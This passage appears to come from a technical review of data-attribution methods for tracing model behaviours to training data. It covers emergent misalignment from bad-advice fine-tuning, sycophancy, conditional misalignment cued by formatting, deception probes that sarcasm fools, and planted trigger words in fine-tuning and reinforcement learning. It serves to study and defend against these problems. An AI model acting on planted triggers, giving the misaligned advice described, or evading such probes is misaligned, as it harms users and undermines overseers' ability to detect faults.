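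Park and colleagues repeated the test with TRAK. Using scores from 100 models, they found sets about as small as those found with datamodels fitted to 50,000 models, even though TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 is below 0.4. Scores with a modest correlation on random subsets can therefore be good enough to find a group with a large effect.

Top-ranked removal has also been tested on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Removing the 400 training pairs that TRAK ranked highest for a given image and caption, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity between the two by 0.36. Removing the 400 nearest neighbors in the model's representation lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect. These are averages over 100 image-caption pairs and ten training runs.

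If retraining without the chosen group flips the model's prediction, removing that group is enough to change the prediction, but removing a smaller group might also work. The result is harder to interpret when the prediction doesn't flip, because the method may have missed the right examples or there may be no small group to find. The number of removals needed to flip a prediction also depends on how confident the model was initially, so a fair comparison of methods has to use the same queries.

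### Training without a construction or a fact

A different approach starts with a group that experimenters have already shown to matter, and asks whether attribution scores can find it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this for pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical constructions, they trained one model on all the text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained the construction. The test was whether a model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect twin:

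- Existential "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Wh-questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- Negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".

They handled facts similarly, with a benchmark of 7,731 relations such as the capital of a country. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in all three wordings of the question. The filter removed every sentence that named both entities in a fact, and any that named only one if that entity was fairly rare. They tested a model trained on Wikipedia as well as the 5.6-billion-token model, and included only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the training text.

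Sindlinger and colleagues then kept the queries that the full model got right but the filtered model got wrong. They scored a sample of about five million training sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, the simpler predecessor of EK-FAC. Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten sentences that contain the construction or, for facts, name both entities. The table gives the highest precision among the three methods.

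| Removed from training | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Best precision at 10 | BM25 (keyword search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Wh-questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, 5.6-billion-token model | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
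| Facts, Wikipedia model | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was always the weakest. To get these results, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for the correct and incorrect twins. This contrast was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items, so an investigator using the method must know what the model could have written instead.

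A top-ranked sentence outside the target group is not necessarily a mistake, since a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn when to use "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. The filter had also removed some of the single-entity sentences, so some of the removed data count as misses in precision at 10. Other top-ranked sentences look more like artifacts. About 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranking to scaling every gradient to the same length.

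The choice of queries is also uncertain, because each comparison uses only one seed. The full and filtered models started from the same weights but saw their data in different orders, so some answers would have changed even without the filter. In the Wikipedia experiment, the filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right. But accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, or about 103 facts, so the filtered model must also have gained roughly 160 facts that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute gains like these to the removal of competing answers. With less text about Warsaw, for example, "Prague" can win as the Czech capital. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain many of the gains and losses. If so, some of the 261 queries never depended on the removed sentences, and low precision on them is weak evidence about the quality of the attribution methods.

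### Planting facts with a known source

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoid this uncertainty by using invented facts. For their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, they fine-tune the language model Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns one fixed, made-up token. A second task uses arbitrary rules for sorting objects into two queues. The model could not have learned any of this in pretraining, so it can learn each fact only from the documents about it. The test questions use wording that appears in none of these documents.

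This design lets researchers vary one property of the data at a time. Yu and colleagues taught 50 facts with 1 to 50 documents each, and measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that a method ranked in its top $N$. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, single lines that copied the wording of the test question but described a different function. These reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero and lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 did well in all these conditions because each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the documents.

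Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to how standard methods score a document. The usual training loss on a token to which the model gives probability $p$ is $-\log p$. Its gradient is related to the gradient of the negative log-odds by

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\, \nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.01 for a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence and 0.8 for one it predicts with 20% confidence. A token that states a fact the model has learned well therefore contributes very little to the document's score, and averaging over the whole document reduces that contribution further.

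They switched to the log-odds gradient, which drops the factor, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For simple gradient similarity, with distractors and 50 documents per fact, recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with top-ten averaging alone, 0.35 with the log-odds gradient alone and 1.00 with both. Making both changes raised recall by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points across all conditions, depending on the method.

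They also tested the changes against retraining on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of short texts labeled with the facts they state. They removed the top-ranked texts, retrained with eight seeds and measured the drop in accuracy on the corresponding facts. When they removed the most texts, the log-odds gradient increased the drop for TRAK from 8% to 40%. Both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity.

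On random subsets, by contrast, dropping the same factor lowered TRAK's LDS in the ablation by Park and colleagues. The two results come from different models and data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, but both may be correct. At the end of training, an example that the model predicts confidently has little effect by itself. That individual effect is what matters when each random subset lacks only some of the similar examples. Removing all of them can still eliminate what the model learned from them. An evaluation on random subsets could therefore favor a method that is worse at finding a group to delete.

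### When three kinds of ground truth disagree

These experiments judge attribution against three standards. The first is the retrained readout, which is the result measured after training without a group. The second is the planted source, a set of documents that experimenters wrote to be the only place where a model could learn something. The third is a human label, which marks a text as relevant because of what it states. Either a person reads the text to label it, or a hand-written rule checks it for two names.

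Labels and retraining disagree sharply on FTRACE-TREX, the benchmark on which Park and colleagues found keyword search better than TRAK at retrieving the labeled texts. Averaged over eight retrained models, accuracy on facts that the original model knew fell by 34% without TRAK's choices, by 12% without the labeled texts and by 10% without BM25's choices. (The standard version of TRAK had a much smaller effect when Yu and colleagues tested it, so the figures from the two experiments are not comparable.)

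Park and colleagues suggest several explanations. Some labels may be wrong. A model might also work out which country the largest pyramid is in by combining two texts that aren't labeled for that question, one stating that the pyramid is in Giza and another that Giza is in Egypt. Or it might learn a pattern, such as calling people from Bulgaria Bulgarian, and apply it to people from Korea.

In a similar case, the Wikipedia model correctly reproduced about 660 of the facts that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, and it still reproduced about 400 of them after the sentences naming both entities were removed. The filter probably missed some sentences that used other names for the entities, but the model may also have guessed many answers from information about one entity.

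Planting documents that state an invented fact settles one retraining result in advance, because a model trained without any of them cannot learn the fact. The effect of removing a single document is still unknown. When 50 documents state the same fact, a near-zero score is a reasonable estimate of the leave-one-out effect of any one of them, even though each is labeled a source in the benchmark. Part of the drop in recall as redundancy increases may therefore come from the difference between the benchmark's labels and leave-one-out effects, rather than from a failure to predict retraining.

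Documents outside the planted source can also affect a model's answers. The distractors in the function task contain no information about the function being tested, so the benchmark treats them as irrelevant. But with ten documents per fact, models trained without distractors answered every test question correctly, while models trained with them averaged 77.5%. The three seeds differed widely, and training with distractors took twice as many steps, which may explain part of the gap. A method that gave the distractors large negative scores could be predicting their effect correctly.

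Measuring the retrained model's output is the relevant standard for a question about cause, but it too shows only the effect of removing that particular group. The 12% fall on FTRACE-TREX shows that the retrained model could usually answer without the labeled texts. The original model may still have learned those facts from the labeled texts, while the retrained model learned them from other texts.

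## Expressing a behavioral disposition as something attribution can score

Most of the tests so far used the loss on a particular text, or the margin on a particular image, as the readout. A disposition is a tendency across many prompts. To measure one, researchers usually sample answers from the model and have a judge, typically another language model, score each answer. Let $J(q,y)$ be the score for answer $y$ to prompt $q$, higher when the answer shows more of the trait. With $Q$ prompts, the readout is

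$$m(\theta) = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_q \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[J(q,y)\big]$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$.

Retraining can use this readout because it only needs the readout's value. Influence functions and metagradients need its derivative with respect to $\theta$, which the judge doesn't provide, because it scores finished text and the score of a given text does not depend on $\theta$. The researcher therefore has to express the behavior in a differentiable form.

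### Why one sample answer is a poor query

The simplest choice is the loss on one answer that shows the trait. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid q) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Every token contributes to the gradient, whether or not it is related to the trait. Suppose a harmful answer about mortgages has 80 tokens. Five express the harmful attitude, ten are stock phrases of advice, and 65 are about mortgages. For simplicity, suppose also that each token's gradient has length 1 and is at right angles to every other token's gradient, so that gradient similarity counts shared tokens. A harmless text with 20 of the mortgage tokens then scores 20, while a harmful text about cooking that shares only the five attitude tokens scores 5.

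Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Influence* that a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They grouped the training data by topic, using features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. The groups that most influenced the loss on this answer concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

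Wording also affects attribution when the query is a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues found that between 2% and 13% of the top-ranked sentences they examined contained a phrase such as "capital of" but neither of the fact's two entities. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that token overlap accounts for much of the measured influence in small models.

However, shared words don't fully explain influence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) looked at sentences that influenced a model's grammar without containing the construction in question. These sentences' word overlap with the queries was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of a matched random group, and about half that of sentences chosen by keyword search.

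### Averaging over many answers

An obvious improvement is to collect $K$ answers that show the trait, on varied subjects, and average:

$$m_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid q_k)$$

This is the average loss with its sign reversed, so a positive attribution score means a training example promotes the answers. The influence function uses the average of the answers' gradients as its query gradient. Quirke and colleagues built this option into their library, following *LESS* (2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data.

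Averaging dilutes what is specific to one answer. With 100 harmful answers on different subjects, the mortgage text's score falls from 20 to 0.2, while the harmful cooking text still scores 5. But averaging preserves what the answers share, including the stock phrases. A text of good advice that contains those ten phrases scores 10, so it still ranks above the harmful cooking text. Another remedy is to clean the target text first. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* does this because unsafe texts also contain a lot of neutral wording.

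The average loss can also change without any change in behavior. If an answer's log-probability rises from −200 to −190, the answer becomes 22,000 times more likely, but the model will still practically never give it. *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap between lowering the loss on reference answers and improving performance measures such as the share of generated programs that pass their tests.

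### Weighting the model's own answers by the judge's scores

Although the judge has no gradient, the average score does, because $\theta$ determines how often each answer occurs. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[J] = \sum_y J(q,y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid q) = \mathbb{E}\big[J(q,y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid q)\big]$$

This identity is the basis of policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning. To use it for attribution, one samples $K$ answers to each prompt, has the judge score them, subtracts the prompt's mean score $\bar J_q$, and weights each answer's gradient by what is left:

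$$\hat g = \frac{1}{QK} \sum_q \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_{qk} - \bar J_q\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_{qk} \mid q)$$

Subtracting a constant from the scores doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p_\theta] = \nabla 1 = 0$. (Subtracting the mean score of the same $K$ answers multiplies the expected gradient by $(K-1)/K$, which doesn't affect rankings.) Centering removes noise. The gradients of ten sampled answers don't average exactly to zero, so without centering, training data that resembles those ten texts would get higher attribution scores even if the judge gave all ten a high score.

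Suppose half of the answers to the mortgage question are harmful and score 9, and the other half are harmless and score 1. The weights are then 4 and −4. All the answers use mortgage words and stock phrases, so these cancel:

| Training text | One harmful answer | Average of 100 harmful answers | Judge-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, about mortgages | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Good advice with the stock phrases | 10 | 10 | 0 |
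| Harmful, about cooking | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Paulo and colleagues used this construction in their career-advice study. The construction only works if the model shows the trait in some answers but not all. When all the answers to a prompt get the same score, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. If the trait appears in 1% of answers, a sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time.

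### Attributing a direction inside the model

Concept Influence replaces the answer's probability with a measurement inside the network. Let $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ on text $x$, a vector with a few thousand entries. A concept direction $v$ is a vector of the same length, chosen so that $v^\top a_\ell$ is high when the text shows the trait. One way to find such a direction is to generate answers at both extremes of the trait and train a linear classifier to separate their activations. Rosser and Lee did this for several behaviors in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*.

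The readout is $m(\theta) = v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta)$, which is differentiable, so it can go straight into the influence function:

$$\tau_i = -\nabla_\theta \big(v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

The text $x$ consists of a prompt and the fine-tuned model's answer to it. Kowal and colleagues chose answers that the judge rated highest for the trait. In the revenge example, the groups with the most influence on an "evil" direction concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. The top group's score was nearly 2,000 times that of the top group for the loss, but the ratio means little because the two readouts have different units.

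### From Concept Influence to a projection

Kowal and colleagues show how this score turns into something much cheaper. (They leave out the minus sign.) Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activation on $x$ with respect to the parameters, let $J_i$ be the same matrix for training example $i$, and let $\delta_i$ be the derivative of that example's loss with respect to its activation. By the chain rule, the query gradient is $J_x^\top v$ and the training gradient is $J_i^\top \delta_i$. (The training gradient also has a part for the layers after $\ell$, but those layers can't affect the readout, so that part drops out once the Hessian is gone.)

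The first simplification sets $H$ to the identity matrix:

$$\tau_i \approx -v^\top M \delta_i, \qquad M = J_x J_i^\top$$

This discards the curvature correction, without which TRAK lost most of its accuracy.

The matrix $M$ describes how a training step that shifts the activation on example $i$ also shifts it on $x$. The second simplification sets $M$ to the identity too, which leaves $-v^\top \delta_i$, a score that doesn't depend on $x$. Using it means assuming that whatever the model learns from the example carries over fully to every prompt, although how far it carries over is the main puzzle in emergent misalignment.

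The third step replaces $-\delta_i$ with a difference between two activations:

$$\tau_i \approx v^\top \big[a_\ell(x_i, y_i) - a_\ell(x_i, y_i')\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the example's prompt, $y_i$ is the answer in the training data and $y_i'$ is the answer the model gives before fine-tuning. This is Projection Difference, a method from the earlier paper *Persona Vectors*. The step is a heuristic. It is plausible because training moves the model from its own answer toward the training answer, but the loss gradient need not be parallel to the difference between the two answers' activations.

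Finally, Vector Filter drops the model's own answer and keeps only $v^\top a_\ell(x_i, y_i)$, so the score doesn't measure whether an example would teach the model anything new. A sycophantic training answer gets a high score even if the model would have given the same answer anyway.

| Method | What the score leaves out | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function on the loss | – | 1,161 s |
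| Concept Influence | – | 1,170 s |
| Projection Difference | Curvature, transfer to other prompts | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | Also what the model already does | 57 s |

Vector Filter is about 20 times faster than the gradient methods, even without counting the time they take to compute the inverse Hessian. Both projection methods also work before fine-tuning, so a developer can use them to screen data.

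### Filtering and retraining with Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The four fine-tuning datasets covered opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half consisted of misaligned opinions, dangerous advice, insecure code or wrong solutions. After ranking the examples, they removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had a judge rate the new model's answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" or sycophancy.

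Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting. For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on all of them. On the code dataset, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full data and about 10 after training on a selected subset.

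The projection methods did better than ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the evaluation, as with opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. This fits the derivation, because a wrong sum has little in common with an evil answer, and $M$ is the term that could connect them. Projection Difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own answer helped because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic. Influence functions also did worse than the projection methods on Llama, though insecure code didn't make that model misaligned, so there was no misalignment to attribute to the code.

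They also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations. Training on all of it raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and an instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but the evil score reached only 0.8. Some of the difference in evil scores may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data.

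The comparison favors Concept Influence in one respect, because the ordinary influence functions used the loss on one to five strongly evil answers, with no harmless answers to cancel what the two kinds of answer have in common. Kowal and colleagues did not test judge-weighted gradients, so their results show that a concept direction works better than a handful of sample answers, but not that it is the best available readout.

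### When the judge misreads the trait

Suppose the judge's score is the sum of the trait and something else, such as bluntness. The judge-weighted gradient is then the sum of a gradient for the trait and a gradient for bluntness, so even accurate attribution will find blunt training examples. Centering the scores for each prompt removes a bias that affects all its answers equally, but not one that depends on how blunt each answer is.

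Judges can be unreliable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same set of answers with different judge models and cutoffs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, the judge classed 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Judge-weighted gradients use the scores themselves, so they depend on the choice of judge but not on the cutoff.

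Paulo and colleagues found that their judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with another model's, and hardly changed when they removed a leading phrase from the judge's instructions, as Gupta and colleagues recommend. However, some of that correlation may reflect differences between prompts, which centering removes, so the relevant measure here is how well the two models' scores agree across different answers to the same prompt.

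Retraining won't reveal the mistake if the same judge scores the retrained model, because removing the blunt examples would make the model less blunt and lower the judge's score for the trait. Averaging over example answers avoids the problem only if people choose the answers. Concept Influence avoids it only if the judge wasn't used to choose the direction or the test answers.

### When the direction also tracks style

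A concept direction can mix the trait with a writing style. Suppose $v$ has a component of 0.8 along the trait and 0.6 along sarcasm. A plainly worded harmful text with trait 1 and sarcasm 0 scores 0.8, while a harmless text with trait 0 and sarcasm 2 scores 1.2.

Gupta and colleagues found this kind of error in two published deception probes, which are linear classifiers on a model's activations. They tested the probes on honest texts that contain false statements, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line. The probes often classified these texts as deceptive.

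Removing the unwanted component is difficult. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that the directions for personality traits such as agreeableness and openness overlap. Forcing the directions to be orthogonal removed the overlap but made them much less effective at changing the model's behavior. Projection Difference cancels any style that the training answer shares with the model's own answer, but not a style that is new to the model. The full Concept Influence formula doesn't remove the unwanted component either, since it estimates the effect on all of $v^\top a_\ell$, including the part that reflects sarcasm.

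This limits what a projection can show about sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared two stages of post-training by projecting their data onto a sycophancy direction. Data from both stages projected positively, and the preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, was not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers used for fine-tuning. These projections describe the content of the data, but measuring how much each stage contributed to the model's sycophancy would require training without that stage.

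### When the prompts lack the context

Some dispositions appear only in contexts that resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with just 20% insecure code.

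Judge-weighted gradients would reveal almost nothing with the standard questions. When 0.4% of answers are misaligned, about 96% of ten-answer samples contain none, so the weights reflect only small differences between acceptable answers. At 22.3%, about 92% of samples contain at least one misaligned answer. Averaging the loss over harmful answers to the standard questions would still produce scores, but for answers the model doesn't give. Concept Influence has a similar problem if the direction is inactive without the cue. Vector Filter's score involves no test prompt, so it might well flag the insecure code, but it can't indicate whether or when the model will misbehave.

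Including the context in the prompts solves this, but it requires knowing or guessing the context. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a model that complied with certain harmful requests only when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers built their direction from requests that included such instructions. Adding the direction to an earlier version of the model, which refused these requests, made it comply, but only when the instruction was present.

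Kowal and colleagues tried to find concept directions without a known context, using a toy model that produced hostile text after a trigger. They looked for internal features that appeared only after training on the triggered examples and used those as the directions. The resulting scores ranked the triggered examples well above the rest, but the model had only 33 million parameters and the behavior was extremely distinctive.

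### What retraining has to show

All three constructions replace the disposition with a proxy: the probability of some example answers, a judge's score, or an internal activation. A high linear datamodeling score shows only that the attribution method predicts the proxy. The attributions are evidence about the disposition only if retraining without the data the method scores highly changes the behavior itself more than retraining without the same amount of randomly chosen data.

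Labeling bad examples more accurately also doesn't necessarily make filtering change the model's behavior more. In a half-good, half-bad version of the career-advice data, a harmfulness classifier called WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, while EK-FAC did so 91.7% of the time. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

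The retrained model should answer prompts that were not used in the attribution, including prompts with the relevant context, and a person or a different judge should score the answers. If the activation along $v$ falls but the model gives harmful advice as often as before, the attribution scores have identified data that affects the activation, but the source of the harmful advice is still unknown.

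## Retraining tests of where a disposition came from

### Which bad advice misaligns a model

The career-advice study by Paulo and colleagues is one of the most thorough tests of whether attribution scores can find the training examples behind a disposition. They retrained once without the highest-scoring fifth of the examples and once without the lowest-scoring fifth. The misalignment rate was about 15 points lower when they removed the highest-scoring fifth.

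Shorter training doesn't explain this gap, which hardly changed when Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant. Ranking the examples by loss or length predicted almost nothing, so these simple statistics can't replace the scores. Gradient similarity worked nearly as well as EK-FAC, and the pattern was the same for bad advice about cars and education.

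The scores came from answers to the same 44 questions later used to measure misalignment, which is a possible weakness. But scores based on only 22 of the questions gave very similar results, and scores based on one category, such as safety, also predicted misalignment on the other categories.

The content of the examples only partly explains their ranking. One of the highest-scoring answers tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. One of the lowest-scoring recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for an advanced one. A language model rated the examples on several properties, and the influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong. However, selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence.

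### Training on each tenth alone

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether the scores rank the examples between the two extremes, which removing the extremes can't show. They sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten bins of 590, and trained models on each bin alone. Models trained on the lowest bin had a misalignment rate about 20 points below that of models trained on a random tenth of the examples, while those trained on the highest bin had a rate about 20 points above it. In the bins between, the rate generally rose with the score, though not at every step.

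The bins measure $f(R)$, the readout after training on a group $R$ alone, while leave-subset-out retraining measures $f(D) - f(D \setminus R)$. The two can differ a lot when data is redundant, and the career-advice data is very redundant. Training on a random 5% of it (295 examples) produced a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on the full dataset. The dataset therefore contains about twenty separate groups that can each misalign the model, and removing one leaves the others. This probably explains why the extreme bins differed by about 40 points, while removing the highest or lowest fifth gave rates only 15 points apart, even though a fifth is twice as much data as a bin.

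Even low-scoring examples can raise misalignment. Depending on which 5% of the data Paulo and colleagues selected, the misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60%, compared with under 5% before fine-tuning. So the same mild bad advice can raise misalignment when a model trains on it alone and lower it when the rest of the data is worse. Only the bottom 1% of examples hardly raised the rate, even when repeated for as many steps as in the full run. The top 1%, repeated in the same way, produced most of the full effect.

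The scores may partly measure how strongly an example teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the lowest-scoring fifth of the examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on all the examples.

### Labeling bad advice and choosing what to remove

A classifier can label bad advice more accurately than an attribution method and still be worse at choosing which examples to remove. On the half-good, half-bad version of the data, every example in the top fifth ranked by the harmfulness classifier WildGuard was bad advice, while about 4% of EK-FAC's top fifth was good advice. Yet removing EK-FAC's choices led to a slightly lower misalignment rate than removing WildGuard's.

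Both methods could remove at most 40% of the bad advice, because they removed a fifth of a dataset that is half bad. The result therefore depended on which bad examples they chose, which labeling accuracy doesn't measure. The difference was clearer in the original dataset, where every example is bad. Removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised the misalignment rate only to about 47%. Paulo and colleagues caution that nobody calibrated WildGuard for this task and that better measures of harmfulness may exist.

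Jaburi and colleagues (2025) had earlier found no such advantage for attribution. They used influence functions to rank examples of bad medical advice, as Epifano (2026) describes in *Correct, Don't Delete*. Removing the top-ranked examples lowered misalignment about as much as removing examples that a safety classifier flagged, and a plain gradient dot product did as well as EK-FAC. Jaburi and colleagues retrained only on the top-ranked and bottom-ranked subsets, so their results support the extremes of the ranking but not the order in between.

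### Scores transfer only partly between models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the filtering on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. In all ten, the misalignment rate was lower after removing the highest-scoring fifth of the examples than after removing the lowest-scoring fifth. But the examples in each group varied from model to model. For the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was usually between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, the correlation was negative for some pairs.

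Seed noise accounts for only part of this disagreement, because two seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. (These scores are fairly stable by the standards of the field. When Panda and colleagues shuffled the training data of a small digit classifier, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn selected quite different examples from run to run.)

Retraining OLMo on data filtered by influence scores from Qwen or Llama changed its misalignment rate in the expected direction, but usually by less than filtering by OLMo's own scores. Scores from a model in the same family did not consistently transfer better than scores from a model in a different family. Influence therefore seems to depend partly on the text and partly on the model that trains on it. An investigator can use a small model's scores as a first guess for a large one, but still needs to check the ranking on the large model.

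### Deleting bad advice or correcting it

Redundancy also explains why deleting bad examples can do so little. Epifano fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary conversations. The resulting models had a misalignment rate of 28.5%. He then picked some of the bad examples at random and either deleted them or replaced each with a correct answer to the same question. Every run had the same number of steps, and each rate is an average over three seeds:

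| Share of bad examples changed | Rate after deleting them | Rate after correcting them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad advice lowered the rate by about 2 points, while correcting the same examples lowered it by about 14. The advantage of correction was statistically significant when 25% or 50% of the bad advice was deleted or corrected, but not at 10%.

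Correction removes bad answers and adds good ones, which can counteract what the model learns from the bad examples that remain, so the 14 points can't be attributed to the original examples alone. Epifano tested this by deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding the same number of correct answers to other medical questions. This gave a rate of 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. About half of correction's advantage over deletion therefore seems to come from adding correct medical answers, whatever the question. Rewording the bad answers without changing the advice had no clear benefit.

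Correction may be the better remedy, but deletion is the right test of what the examples contributed.

### A trigger planted in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the training set exists before the run begins, but in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, called rollouts, and then trains on them according to the rewards they receive. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) asks whether attribution can find the rollouts from which a model learned a behavior. The accompanying test suite, BehaviorTrace, plants a behavior with a known cause. When a prompt contains the made-up word "frobnitz", the model should answer "QZXBT", which is also made up.

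The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was first trained for 200 steps on ten examples of the association. It was then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several rollouts for the same prompt. During the first 200 GRPO steps, some of the rollouts that contained "QZXBT" received a bonus of 8. The test measured how often the model produced the word across 20 test prompts.

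Leave-out retraining confirmed that rollouts with the bonus caused part of the behavior. Removing them lowered the readout by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, or seven, three and six of the 20 prompts. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change it on any seed. On the first seed, the word still appeared on about 65% of prompts after the bonus rollouts were removed, because the ten initial examples had already taught some of the association.

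These retraining runs came from a closely matched earlier setup where the bonus applied throughout training instead of only at the start. They also predate the checks that Nautiyal added for problems such as partly resumed runs. They are good evidence that the bonus can teach the behavior, but they didn't remove the exact rollouts that the attribution methods had to find.

### Gradient size and fluency can look like attribution

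On the planted trigger, attribution beat guessing but was no clear improvement on ranking rollouts by gradient size alone. Nautiyal ranked the rollouts with three gradient-based attribution methods, then took as many from the top as had received the bonus. Between 38% and 42% of these had received it, compared with about 9% for guessing. Ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about the behavior, gave 39% to 42% and matched or beat the best attribution method on two of three seeds.

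Gradient size is informative here because of how GRPO works. It converts the reward $r_k$ of each rollout into an advantage, which determines how strongly training promotes or discourages that rollout:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. If four rollouts all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one of the four also gets the bonus, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others' are about −0.6. The bonus therefore creates updates where there might otherwise be none. A large gradient shows that an update took place, but not which rollout carried the behavior.

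Each of these gradients combined all the rollouts in a training step, so they could not distinguish between rollouts from the same step. Nautiyal then sampled new rollouts from the step-100 checkpoint and computed a gradient for each one. By that step, 82% to 93% of rollouts contained the trigger word, so rollouts without it were unusual for the model and tended to have a low probability. Ranking rollouts by their probability under the model, which Nautiyal calls fluency, separated those with the trigger word from those without it at least as well as every gradient method.

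After a correction for fluency, the results depended on the seed. The table gives the probability of ranking a rollout with the trigger word above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. "Direction" is the similarity between a rollout's gradient and the gradient of the behavior:

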